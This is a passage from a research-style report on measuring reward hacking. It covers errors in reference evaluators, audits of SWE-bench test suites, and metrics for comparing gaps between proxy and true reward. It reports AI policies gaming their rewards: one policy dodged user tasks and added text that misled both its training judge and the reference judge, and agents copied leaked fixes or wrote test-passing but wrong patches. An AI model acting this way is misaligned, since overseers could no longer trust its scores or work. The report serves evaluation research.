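Researchers could measure the effect of an invented statistic by deleting it from an argument and asking new evaluators to judge the rest. They would have to rewrite the whole argument to remove a persuasive style, which might also make it less clear. Two editors could produce versions with different approval rates. Showing evaluators the answer without an argument would give a more consistent baseline, but it would also remove any honest explanation.

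Reading the argument closely doesn't fully solve the problem either. Wen and colleagues warn that developers, including themselves, can be misled in the same way as the evaluators when they check a few outputs by hand.

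## What happens when the reference is wrong or can be fooled too?

Every comparison so far has treated the reference as correct, but hidden tests, human labels and expert verdicts all contain errors. These errors change how much gaming a study reports even when the policy and the reward stay the same.

Suppose a reward accepts 100 outputs, of which 20 are truly wrong. One team checks them with hidden tests that catch half of the wrong outputs and never reject a correct one. The tests reject 10 outputs, so the team reports that 10% of accepted outputs are wrong. A second team asks experts, who catch 90% of the wrong outputs but also reject 5% of the correct ones. The experts reject 18 wrong outputs and 4 correct ones, so this team reports 22%.

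### Correcting for ordinary mistakes

A team that knows how often its reference errs can work backwards to the true figure. It needs the detection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the reference rejects, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Both kinds of rejection contribute to the reported rate:

reported rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

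Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

For the hidden tests this is (10% − 0%) / (50% − 0%) = 20%, and for the experts it is (22% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 20%.

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate the two rates from a calibration sample of outputs that both the judge and people have labelled, and treat the human labels as the truth.

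The corrected figure is only as accurate as those estimates. If the first team had tried its hidden tests on 20 programs known to be wrong and caught 10, the real detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%, which would put the corrected figure anywhere from 33% down to 14%. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. With that judge, narrowing the true accuracy of the answers to a ten-point range takes about 200 human labels, however many answers the judge scores.

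The formula can also return impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that three of four corrected rates fell below zero when one of the error rates was estimated from only three labelled examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a larger calibration sample of 164 pairs and measured a detection rate of 87.1% and a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, but it still has to set the corrected rate to zero whenever the reported rate is below 3.2%.

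*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out a related problem with references that barely distinguish right from wrong. If a reference rejects 30% of wrong outputs and 25% of correct ones, the denominator is only five points, so a one-point change in the reported rate moves the answer by 20 points.

The calibration sample also has to come from outputs that the reward accepted. Hidden tests might catch 80% of all wrong programs because many of those programs crash on any input, but the visible tests have already removed the ones that crash. If the hidden tests catch only 50% of the wrong programs that remain, using 80% in the formula gives an estimate of 12.5% when the true rate is 20%.

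### How often test suites are wrong

Researchers have audited the test suites of SWE-bench especially closely. SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks in which an AI agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project. A fix counts if it passes hidden tests, which the project's own developers usually wrote.

These tests often reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. Because OpenAI selected tasks that o3 struggled with, the share of flawed tasks in the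 full set of 500 is probably lower. It would be about 16% if all the other tasks were sound.

A second audit, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covered the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter marked 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

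Unfair tests are more common on harder tasks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flagged tests that went beyond the description in 13% of SWE-bench Verified tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes to fix, and in 58% of those estimated to take more than an hour. A study of gaming on hard tasks may therefore report a larger gap partly because its reference rejects more correct work.

Tests also accept wrong work. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked AI models to write patches (code changes) that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problem. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the developers' fix on at least one input. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on an average of 57.8% over three runs.

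The first version of the paper gave 28.6%, which Arunkumar and colleagues cite as 28.5%. Rajan lowered the figure after finding that the supposed exploits on three of the 14 tasks were effectively the developers' own fix. The newer figures could still be too high, because a patch can behave differently from the reference without being wrong. The rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8% when only inputs described in the task are counted. The tasks also came from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the attacker could see part of the developers' fix, which a policy in training normally can't.

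These rates describe what a determined attacker can get past the tests. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often ordinary passing solutions are wrong, using 4,487 of them from five coding benchmarks. For each solution, an AI agent wrote new tests for requirements that the solution might violate and discarded any test that the developers' solution failed. A second agent checked that the remaining tests matched the task description. By this method, 34.4% of the passing solutions were wrong.

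A different audit of one of the five benchmarks, DeepSWE, produced a very different answer. Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of its passing solutions, while Rajan examined 1,344 passing solutions and confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. Rajan's intermediate counts suggest a reason:

| Stage of Rajan's audit | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the benchmark's tests | 1,344 | 100% |
| Behaved differently from the developers' solution on a stated requirement | 542 | 40% |
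| Called wrong by two AI reviewers | 47 | 3.5% |
| Confirmed wrong by a stricter AI review | 12 | 0.9% |

The two audits covered different models and solutions, but much of the gap between 43.5% and 0.9% may come from what each counts as wrong. Rajan describes 0.9% as a lower bound. Neither audit had people label the solutions, so there are no independent labels to check the two figures against.

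The correction needs the detection and false-alarm rates for a particular set of outputs, so most of these figures can't be used in it directly. For example, the share of tasks with unfair tests can differ from the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, because a task with one unfair test may still accept most correct solutions.

Writing more tests raises the detection rate but can also raise the false-alarm rate. When Rajan had an AI model write tests to block known exploits, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected the developers' own fix. Human effort helps but doesn't remove the problem. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes three rounds of repairs to SWE-bench Pro, the last of which discarded 89 tasks. Rajan's attacks still succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired set.

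### How often people are wrong

Researchers rarely have anything better to compare human experts with, so they usually report how often experts disagree. This gives a rough idea of the error rate. If two experts each judge 10% of outputs wrongly, and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on the 2 × 10% × 90% = 18% of outputs where exactly one of them is wrong.

Expert graders in the studies described earlier agreed with each other on between 58% and 95% of outputs, though the lowest figure came from only ten pairs. By the same calculation, each expert would be wrong about 30% of the time at the lowest agreement rate and 3% at the highest. The true error rates could be higher, because experts who share a misconception agree while both are wrong, or lower, because some disagreements are about questions with more than one defensible answer.

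SWE-bench Verified shows that several experts can miss the same problem. Before its release in 2024, three experts independently reviewed every candidate task, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound. A later audit found flaws in about 82 of them.

Human labels are also a weaker check if the labeller has seen the proxy's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that showing the AI judge's verdict on its labelling form pulls the labels towards the judge. For the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI asked engineers to form their own view before reading the AI system's analysis.

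### When one exploit fools both

The correction assumes that the reference's error rate stays the same. Training can break this assumption if the policy finds an exploit that fools both the reference and the reward. The hidden tests from the opening example, for instance, might still catch half of the ordinary errors but miss every output that uses the new exploit.

| | Before training | After training |
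|---|---|---|
| Accepted outputs | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong because of ordinary errors | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong because of the shared exploit | 0 | 20 |
| Rejected by the hidden tests | 10 | 10 |
| Rate after correction | 20% | 20% |
| True rate | 20% | 40% |

The detection rate has fallen from 50% to 25%, but the team still uses 50% and sees no change. New calibration labels would reveal the fall only if the people providing them could recognise the exploit. In the extreme case, every wrong output uses the exploit and the reference rejects nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes the general point that no reweighting can recover the true rate from a checker that reports no problems.

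Programs and their hidden tests can share an exploit because they usually run in the same environment. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an early case where the software under repair was the interpreter for the PHP programming language. The patched interpreter also helped run the tests, so a bad patch could influence its own test results.

Leaked answers are a more common problem. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, left the developers' fix in the project's history, where an agent could find it. It also reports that another collection, SWE-rebench V2, included the names of hidden tests in its feedback. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its model rankings after finding that some models had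 copied solutions from project histories.

An agent that copies the developers' fix passes both the visible and hidden tests, so the gap between the two scores is zero. Its patch also matches the fix that auditors use for comparison. The code works, but through training on this reward the policy has learned to look for the answer instead of solving the problem, and comparing test results can't detect that.

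Keeping tests hidden also doesn't make them fully independent. Wu and colleagues point out that a model that writes both the patch and the tests may misinterpret the task the same way each time. An agent that thinks a discount should apply before tax, when the customer wanted it after tax, would write a wrong program and then a test that the program passes.

### A policy that fooled its reference judge

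*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* shows a policy learning an exploit that fools both the judge it is trained against and the reference judge. The researchers trained small AI judges to imitate the scores of their reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and then trained policies against the small judges. Some of the small judges reasoned before giving a score, and others scored immediately.

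With judges that scored without reasoning first, the reference judge exposed the gaming, as described earlier. But with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference judge's scores rose along with the reward, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster.

A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to avoid the user's task and add text that misled the judge about whether this was an appropriate response. It did so consistently in the 100 or so examples the researchers read. Anyone looking only at the gap would have concluded that the reasoning judges had largely prevented gaming.

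Policies in a preliminary experiment had produced manipulative outputs, so the reference judge's instructions already included rules against them. The researchers revised the instructions several times to target the new pattern, but the judge still missed it.

The exploit also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of replies, the policy beat the baseline model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons and ranked above Gemini 2.5. It scored lower, at 39%, on the benchmark's hard prompts, and policies trained from two other starting models didn't do as well. Switching to an AI reference from a different company may therefore not be enough to expose an exploit.

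Training the judges on the reference judge's written reasoning, as well as its scores, seems to have mattered. When the researchers left out the written reasoning, the policies earned high scores only from the judges they trained against, and the reference judge's scores again revealed the gaming. Yet for the 4-billion-parameter judge, leaving out the reasoning barely changed agreement with the reference on ordinary outputs (alpha was 0.851 without it and 0.859 with it). A plausible explanation is that a judge that learns to reason like the reference also acquires its weaknesses. High agreement before the policies are trained therefore doesn't show whether an exploit of one judge will fool the other.

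The simplest safeguard is for people to read a random sample of the outputs that both the proxy and the reference accepted, since a shared exploit would be among them. If they find nothing wrong in 100 outputs, the true share of bad ones is probably below 3%. This only works if the readers can recognise the exploit, which is easier when a chatbot avoids the question than when it invents a statistic.

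### From judge to human to expert

Human judgement is the proxy in studies of human approval but the reference in many studies of AI judges, so the two kinds of study are hard to compare. An AI judge that perfectly imitated hurried raters would have a gap of zero when checked against them, even though it would accept every wrong answer they accept.

Researchers can connect the two comparisons because gaps add:

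judge − expert = (judge − human) + (human − expert).

Suppose the judge, hurried raters and experts all evaluate the same 100 answers. The judge accepts 80, the raters 75 and the experts 60. Measured against the experts, the judge's gap is 20 points and the raters' gap is 15. But if a study of the judge used the raters as its reference, it would report a gap of only 5 points. The judge would then appear to be a better reward than human approval if a separate study had measured the raters against the experts and reported their gap of 15.

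The sign of each gap matters when the gaps are added. If the judge were stricter than the raters and accepted only 70 answers, its gap would be −5 points against the raters and −5 + 15 = 10 points against the experts.

The two gaps can be added only if both comparisons use the same outputs and the same units. Published studies rarely meet this condition. For example, if one study measures a policy trained on an AI judge's scores and another measures a policy trained on human approval, the gaps describe different outputs and can't be added.

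Disagreement rates can't be added this way even when the outputs are the same. Suppose the judge disagrees with the raters on 15% of answers, the raters disagree with the experts on 20%, and every verdict is either "right" or "wrong".

- If the judge departs from the raters only where the raters are at odds with the experts, it sides with the experts each time. The judge and the experts then disagree on just 20% − 15% = 5% of answers.
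- If the two sets of disagreements don't overlap, the judge and the experts disagree on 15% + 20% = 35%.
- If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, the figure is 29%.

Readers can therefore infer little about a judge's agreement with experts from a paper that reports only its agreement with ordinary raters. Having the judge, ordinary raters and experts all label the same small sample would measure this directly.

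Evaluations of test suites can be circular in a similar way. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures how well AI-written tests separate correct patches from incorrect ones, but it uses the official tests to decide which patches are correct. More than half of its 619 tasks come from SWE-bench Pro. If an official test rejects a correct patch, a new test that accepts the patch will count as wrong.

### Which reference is most exposed

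A proxy and its reference are more likely to be fooled by the same exploit when they are the same kind of evaluator and look at the same evidence. Hidden tests catch stored answers because they use different inputs, but they can miss tampering and leaked solutions that affect the whole environment. Engineers can fix many of these problems once they know about them. *Avalon-M1* reports 305 fixes to its training environments during a single run.

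Experts who recheck human approval read the same persuasive text as the original raters, so it can fool them too, though their knowledge gives them some protection. An answer key like QuALITY's avoids this problem.

Human labels are a fairly good check on an AI judge, because text designed to confuse a language model often looks strange to a person. But many recent studies use a stronger AI judge instead of people, which makes the reference for AI judges the easiest of the three to fool in practice. The stronger judge is often a similar model reading the same text, and experiments have shown a policy fooling both. If researchers checked AI judges only against human labels, expert re-evaluation would probably be the easiest to fool.

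When the same exploit fools both a reward and its reference, the measured gap between them is too small, so the reward whose reference is easiest to fool this way can look the least gamed. Suppose 30% of the outputs accepted by a test suite are wrong, and the same is true of an AI judge. Hidden tests that catch 80% of the wrong programs would flag 24% of the accepted outputs. A reference judge that catches only 30% of the wrong answers, because it shares the training judge's weaknesses, would flag 9%. The AI judge would then appear much harder to game, even though the two rewards accept wrong outputs equally often. Hidden tests that also rejected correct programs would widen the difference further.

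## Can the three gaps be expressed in the same units?

A gap of 20 points can mean 20 extra approvals per 100 answers when people give the reward, an extra fifth of a rubric's weight when an AI judge does, or 20 extra tests passed per 100 when a program does. Comparing the gaps requires a scale whose unit means the same thing for all three.

### What the raw units mean

| Unit | What a difference means | What a ratio means |
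|---|---|---|
| Approval percentage | 80% is 20 more approvals per 100 outputs than 60% | 80% is twice as many approvals as 40% |
| Preference win rate | 70% is 10 more wins per 100 comparisons than 60%, against the same opponent | 60% is twice as many wins as 30%, but not twice the quality |
| Rubric points | More of the weight met, on the same rubric | Twice the weight met, which depends on how the author weighted the criteria |
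| Reward-model score | A predicted chance of being preferred, if the scores are well calibrated | Nothing |
| Test pass rate | More tests passed, in the same test suite | Twice as many tests passed, but not twice as close to a working program |

A win rate depends on the opponent. A chatbot that wins 70% of comparisons with a weak model might win only 40% against a strong one. A reply can also win when both replies are wrong. Subtracting a share of correct answers from a win rate therefore gives a meaningless number.

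Reward-model scores are the hardest to interpret. The formula that Christiano and colleagues used depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves its predictions unchanged. Scores of 12 and 6 would become 112 and 106, and a reply that had seemed twice as good would seem about 6% better. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that a reward model trained on enough comparisons recovers the real reward, except for an added constant.

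A reply that scores one point higher than another should have a 73% chance of being preferred, but the scores can imply a chance that is too high or too low. Gao and colleagues trained their reward models on labels that always favoured the better reply, even when it was only slightly better, and had to rescale the scores afterwards.

Sometimes no set of scores fits people's preferences. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, scores can fit exactly only if people also prefer A to C 88% of the time. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that an exact fit exists only if preferences are consistent in this way around every loop of comparisons. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no exact fit exists, the best-fitting scores depend on which outputs people compared. The same output could then get a different score if a company collected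 different pairs.

Programmatic rewards aren't always pass rates either. Ackermann and colleagues note that these rewards often add points for correct formatting to points for a correct answer. If formatting earns 0.2 and correctness 0.8, a model that formats every answer properly and gets them all wrong has an average reward of 0.2. A model that answers 20% of questions perfectly and gets both the formatting and the answer wrong on the rest has the same average.

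Even two rewards of the same type can be hard to compare. A reward model built by a company may reflect the company's policies, such as which requests a chatbot should refuse, and Gehrmann calls such models "inherently not comparable".

### Why percentages aren't enough

Researchers can turn most of these scores into percentages by choosing a threshold above which an output counts as accepted, but this doesn't show which reward is worst. In the invented results below, each reward source has judged 100 outputs from its own kind of task.

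| | People | AI judge | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct by the reference | 60 | 30 | 85 |
| Correct and accepted | 60 | 21 | 85 |
| Wrong by the reference | 40 | 70 | 15 |
| Wrong but accepted | 20 | 28 | 12 |
| **Gap (points)** | **20** | 19 | 12 |
| **False-pass rate** | 50% | 40% | **80%** |
| **Wrong-among-passes rate** | 25% | **57%** | 12% |

People have the largest gap, the verifier has the highest false-pass rate, and the judge has the highest wrong-among-passes rate. Each statistic suits a different purpose:

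- The gap suits a developer who wants to know how much of a reported score to believe.
- The false-pass rate comes closest to describing how weak the check itself is.
- The wrong-among-passes rate matters to a user who sees only accepted outputs.

The rankings differ partly because the tasks differ in difficulty. The gap combines the two kinds of error with the share of outputs that are right and wrong:

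gap = false-pass rate × share wrong − false-rejection rate × share correct.

The false-rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the proxy rejects. For the judge it is 9 out of 30, or 30%, so the gap is 40% × 70% − 30% × 30% = 28 − 9 = 19 points. The judge accepts a smaller share of wrong outputs than the people do, but it is given far more of them, so its gap is almost as large as theirs.

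One remedy is to recalculate the measures for the same mix of outputs. If each source kept its error rates but judged 60 correct and 40 wrong outputs, the gaps would be 20 points for people, −2 for the judge and 32 for the verifier. The share of passes that were wrong would be 25%, 28% and 35%, respectively. The verifier would be worst on all three measures.

This calculation assumes that error rates stay the same on easier or harder tasks, which is doubtful because the mix of obvious and subtle errors would change too.

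### Standardised scores

Another option is to measure every change against the normal variation in the scores:

standardised score = (score − average for the starting policy) / standard deviation for the starting policy.

The standard deviation describes how widely the scores vary. If training raises a proxy's average score from 50 to 70, and the standard deviation was 10, the proxy has risen by 2 standard deviations. If the reference rises by 1 standard deviation, the standardised gap is 1.

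*Correlated Proxies* uses standardised scores to define a reasonable proxy. In its traffic simulation, the true objective is to reduce total commuting time and the proxy is average vehicle speed. Minutes can't be subtracted from kilometres per hour, but standardising both measures makes it possible to check whether they move together. They did under ordinary driving, but after a policy was trained on speed, the relationship broke down and the policy did worse on commuting time than the one it started from.

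Gao and colleagues standardised their scores in a similar way. They shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the reference's scores to a standard deviation of 1. They then rescaled each proxy to match the reference's preferences as closely as possible, which let them subtract one score from the other. The method worked well there because the proxies and the reference were all reward models for the same task and scored the same outputs.

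The size of a standard deviation changes from task to task. If a policy passes 50% of its tasks, the standard deviation of its pass/fail scores is 50 percentage points, and a five-point improvement is 0.10 standard deviations. If it passes 90%, the standard deviation is 30 points, and the same improvement is 0.17. One standard deviation of essay quality may also matter more or less than one standard deviation of program correctness.

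Setting the starting average to zero also removes any gap that existed before training. If a judge overrates answers by 20 points both before and after training, the standardised gap may be close to zero. This scale is suitable for measuring how much a gap has grown, but it hides the gap's total size.

### Selection error

Selection error avoids units altogether because it uses only the order of the scores:

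selection error = (reversed pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs that the reference ranks.

Suppose the 100 outputs for each of the three sources in the table all answer a single question. The reference ranks every pair of one correct and one wrong answer. People judged 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, which make 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. They accepted all the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones, so 60 × 20 = 1,200 pairs are tied and the other 1,200 are in the right order. Half of the ties count as errors, so the error rate is 600 / 2,400, or 25%.

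| | People | AI judge | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of one correct and one wrong output | 2,400 | 2,100 | 1,275 |
| Correct output preferred | 1,200 | 882 | 255 |
| Tied | 1,200 | 966 | 1,020 |
| Wrong output preferred | 0 | 252 | 0 |
| Selection error | 25% | 35% | 40% |

For rewards that only accept or reject, selection error is the average of the false-pass and false-rejection rates, so it doesn't depend on how many outputs were correct. This avoids one of the problems with the gap. Selection error also works for rubric points and reward-model scores, whatever their zero point or scale.

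Arunkumar and colleagues favour this measure because the order of scores determines which of several outputs a developer would select and whether training makes an output more or less likely. The measure requires several outputs for each task and a reference that can rank them. Pairs should come from the same task, because Landesberg found that a judge can track quality across prompts but still choose poorly between replies to the same prompt.

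Selection error ignores the size of a mistake, so preferring a slightly worse summary counts the same as preferring a dangerous one. It also counts two ties the same as one reversal. A reward that gives every output the same score has a selection error of 50% and gives the policy no training signal. A reward that reverses half of all pairs also has a selection error of 50%, but it can push the policy towards worse outputs.

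The direction of the errors also matters. In one set of runs, Arunkumar and colleagues found that the same amount of selection error reduced true performance 2.3 times as much when the verifier overrated outputs on average as when it underrated them. They adjusted for how often training had any differences in reward to learn from. A second set of runs gave a ratio of 3.2, but with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so the evidence that overrating does more harm is stronger than the evidence for how much more.

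Another limitation is that a policy may rarely produce the outputs a reward gets wrong. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested whether AI judges would accept answers with no real content. One judge accepted the bare phrase "Thought process:" on 1.5% of 471 problems. Policies wrote answers of this kind at most 4.4% of the time, so fewer than 0.17 responses per training step would have earned a reward this way, and the researchers decided not to train against that judge. If the policy had written the phrase in half its answers, the same weakness would have mattered much more.

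### Distances between reward functions

Two rewards can give different scores and still encourage the same behaviour. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does shaping, which adds intermediate rewards that cancel out over time, such as points that a robot gains for approaching its goal and loses when it retreats.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that ignores these differences, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). The calculation has three steps:

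1. Adjust both rewards to remove any shaping.
2. Apply both rewards to a broad sample of the steps a policy might take, and compute the correlation ρ between them.
3. Convert the correlation into a distance:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. For a chatbot that writes one reply per prompt, removing shaping would roughly mean subtracting each prompt's average score. Landesberg's within-prompt correlation of 0.27 would then give a distance of about 0.60, compared with 0.51 for the pooled correlation of 0.47.

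The result depends heavily on the sample in step 2. To show this, Gleave and colleagues built a faulty reward called Mirage for a maze task. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it paid more than the real goal did. They compared it with a reward learned from labelled examples:

| Reward | Distance from true reward, random exploration | Distance, mixed exploration | True return of a policy trained on it |
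|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Returns closer to zero are better. With random exploration, Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than the learned reward did, because random movement rarely reached the remote spot. But a policy trained on Mirage did far worse than one trained on the learned reward. Mixing random movement with an expert's routes covered more of the maze and revealed the problem with Mirage.

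This is a serious weakness for measuring gaming, because the faults that policies exploit may be rare in ordinary outputs. If one reply in a million contains a phrase that fools an AI judge, a sample of 10,000 replies will probably miss it. But sampling can also be too broad. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on situations unlike their training data, where their scores are inaccurate.

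Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticise EPIC because it can report a positive distance between two rewards that rank every policy identically. Their alternative, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), also takes account of how actions change the environment. It first converts each reward R to a standard form c(R), which removes shaping and other differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. It then divides by the overall size n of the result, and measures the distance m between the two:

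STARC distance = m(c(R₁) / n(c(R₁)), c(R₂) / n(c(R₂))).

The distance is zero only if both rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also limits how much true reward a policy can lose when it changes in a way that the proxy doesn't penalise:

true reward lost / (best possible true reward − worst possible) ≤ U × STARC distance.

U is a constant. If the true reward can range from 0 to 50 and a change of policy lowers it by 5, the loss is 10% of the range. Expressing losses this way is useful even without the rest of the method, because a loss of 5 would be minor if the range were 1,000 and severe if it were 6.

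In tests on 49,152 pairs of randomly generated rewards, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the true reward lost, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. The environments had only 32 states, so the researchers could calculate everything exactly. For a simulated robot arm, they had to estimate the distance from samples, and two equivalent rewards came out about 0.90 apart on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimates still put the rewards in the expected order, so that order was more reliable than the estimated distances.

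*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves the distance to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports that almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, which means they are unrelated. With ordinary straight-line distance, unrelated rewards should be about 0.71 apart, as they are under EPIC. Values from different papers may therefore not be comparable if the papers use different versions of the distance.

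Neither method puts the three gaps on one scale in practice. Both require the true reward, or a substitute for it, on a wide range of outputs, and Gleave and colleagues say this is rarely available outside benchmarks. STARC's guarantee also applies only within one environment, so a distance of 0.2 may permit a larger loss in a coding task than in a writing task.

Gleave and colleagues suggest using a shared stand-in for the true reward, because EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality. Suppose the stand-in is within 0.10 of the true reward, and two judges are 0.30 and 0.45 from the stand-in. The first judge must then be between 0.20 and 0.40 from the true reward, and the second between 0.35 and 0.55. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell for certain which judge is better, even with a fairly good stand-in.

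### True performance lost

The most direct scale is the damage a faulty reward does, compared with a control copy of the model trained on the reference:

performance lost = true score after training on the reference − true score after training on the proxy.

Dividing by the gain that training on the reference achieved gives a figure without units:

share of gain lost = performance lost / (true score after training on the reference − true score before training).

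If accuracy starts at 60% and training raises it to 75% with the reference but only 66% with the proxy, the proxy loses 9 of a possible 15 points, or 60% of the gain. This is the training counterpart of Landesberg's recovery formula. A value above 100% means the policy ended worse than it started.

In the access-control experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, training on a proxy that ignored irrelevant extras left the true score below its starting value. The score began at 0.731 and averaged 0.871 after training on the exact reward, but 0.653 after training on the proxy. The difference of 0.218 is about 156% of the available gain of 0.140.

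Arunkumar and colleagues did not get the same loss when they repeated the experiment with different software, models and settings. Performance fell by between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten further runs with the same proxy, although the proxy still overrated the policy's explanations. They tested several possible causes of the difference, including numerical precision and the number of parameters trained, and none accounted for it. In one comparison, starting from a better model increased the loss from 0.017 to 0.087. The loss therefore depends on the model and training method as well as the reward, so two rewards can be compared on this scale only if everything else in the training is the same.

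Random errors can cause as large a loss as gaming. In the original experiment, a verifier that randomly misread 15% of the factors caused a loss of 0.19 in one run and 0.22 in another, although the policy had not learned to exploit anything.

Conversely, a learned reward can be faulty without causing any loss during the test. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers destination A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that wrongly ranks C above B. A policy trained on it still goes to A, so the loss is zero. If A later becomes unavailable, the policy goes to C, the user's least preferred choice.

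The method also requires training on the reference, which is expensive if experts must re-evaluate every output. The share of gain lost becomes unstable when there is little to gain. If the reference raises accuracy from 60% to 61% and the proxy lowers it to 59%, the share lost is 200%, even though the two policies differ by only two points.

### Linking the rewards through shared outputs

Exam designers face a similar problem when different students take different exams. Suppose one class averages 70% on exam A and another averages 60% on exam B. Exam B might be harder, or its class might be weaker. If the exams share 20 questions and each class averages 14 of them right, the classes are probably about equally able. Exam B is then about 10 points harder, and a score of 60% on it corresponds to roughly 70% on exam A.

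Shared questions can link two exams only if both exams test the same subject and the questions are typical of both.

For reward gaming, the shared items would be outputs that people, an AI judge and a verifier all score, along with one common reference. For example, programmers could spend a few minutes reviewing each of 200 short Python functions, an AI judge could score the same functions, and a program could run a few visible tests on them. A thorough hidden test suite, checked by experts, would provide the reference. Differences between the three gaps then couldn't come from one source having easier tasks or a stricter reference, although researchers would still need to check the reference for errors.

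The 200 functions should include some from policies trained against each of the three rewards, so that each reward is tested on outputs shaped by its own weaknesses.

Wen and colleagues came fairly close to expressing the three gaps in the same units. In their programming task, people and a two-test reward assessed the same programs, and a full test suite provided the reference, but there was no AI judge.

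Most open-ended tasks have no verifier, so the tasks that all three rewards can score are largely limited to programming, mathematics and questions with known answers. Researchers could try to extend the comparison by using human scores as a link. People and an AI judge would both score essays, and people and a verifier would both score programs. This works only if people make mistakes at the same rate on both tasks, and raters who readily notice a bad argument may still miss a bug.

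### Equal rates and unequal harm

Even with shared outputs, an error count gives every error the same weight. Two rewards might each have a wrong-among-passes rate of 10% even though one accepts reports with a misaligned table and the other accepts advice to take twice the safe dose of a drug.

Researchers could weight each error by the harm it would cause:

harm per accepted output = total harm of the accepted errors / number of accepted outputs.

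We can count the errors of each kind, but somebody has to decide how much worse a serious error is than a minor one. Suppose one reward accepts 20 minor errors per 100 accepted outputs, and another accepts 5 serious ones. If a serious error is 10 times as harmful, the second reward is worse, because its 5 errors do as much harm as 50 minor ones. If a serious error is only 3 times as harmful, they do as much harm as 15 minor ones, and the first reward is worse. The two rewards are equal when a serious error is 4 times as harmful.

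## At what point in training should the gaps be compared?

In *Rubric Dropout*, the gap on medical questions grew from 29 points around step 240 of training to 44 points by step 600, although the training judge was the same at both points. The stronger judge's score peaked near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. Stopping at the peak would have made the same reward look much less gamed.

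A reward's gap therefore depends on the level of optimisation pressure. To compare two rewards, researchers need a way to decide when the pressure on both is equal.

### Distance from the starting policy

The usual measure of pressure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far a policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy:

KL = average of log(probability of the output now / its probability at the start).

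The average covers outputs from the current policy, and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose a chatbot opens half of its replies with a compliment. If training leaves the policy unchanged, KL is 0. If training raises that share to 90% and changes nothing else, KL is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If it instead raises the share to 100%, KL is log 2, or about 0.69.

Researchers can calculate KL without a reference or human labels. They often plot results against its square root, d = √KL, because proxy scores tend to rise roughly in proportion to d.

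In an invented example, the gap is 4d points when people give the reward and 1.5d² points when an AI judge does.

| d | KL | Gap, people | Gap, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
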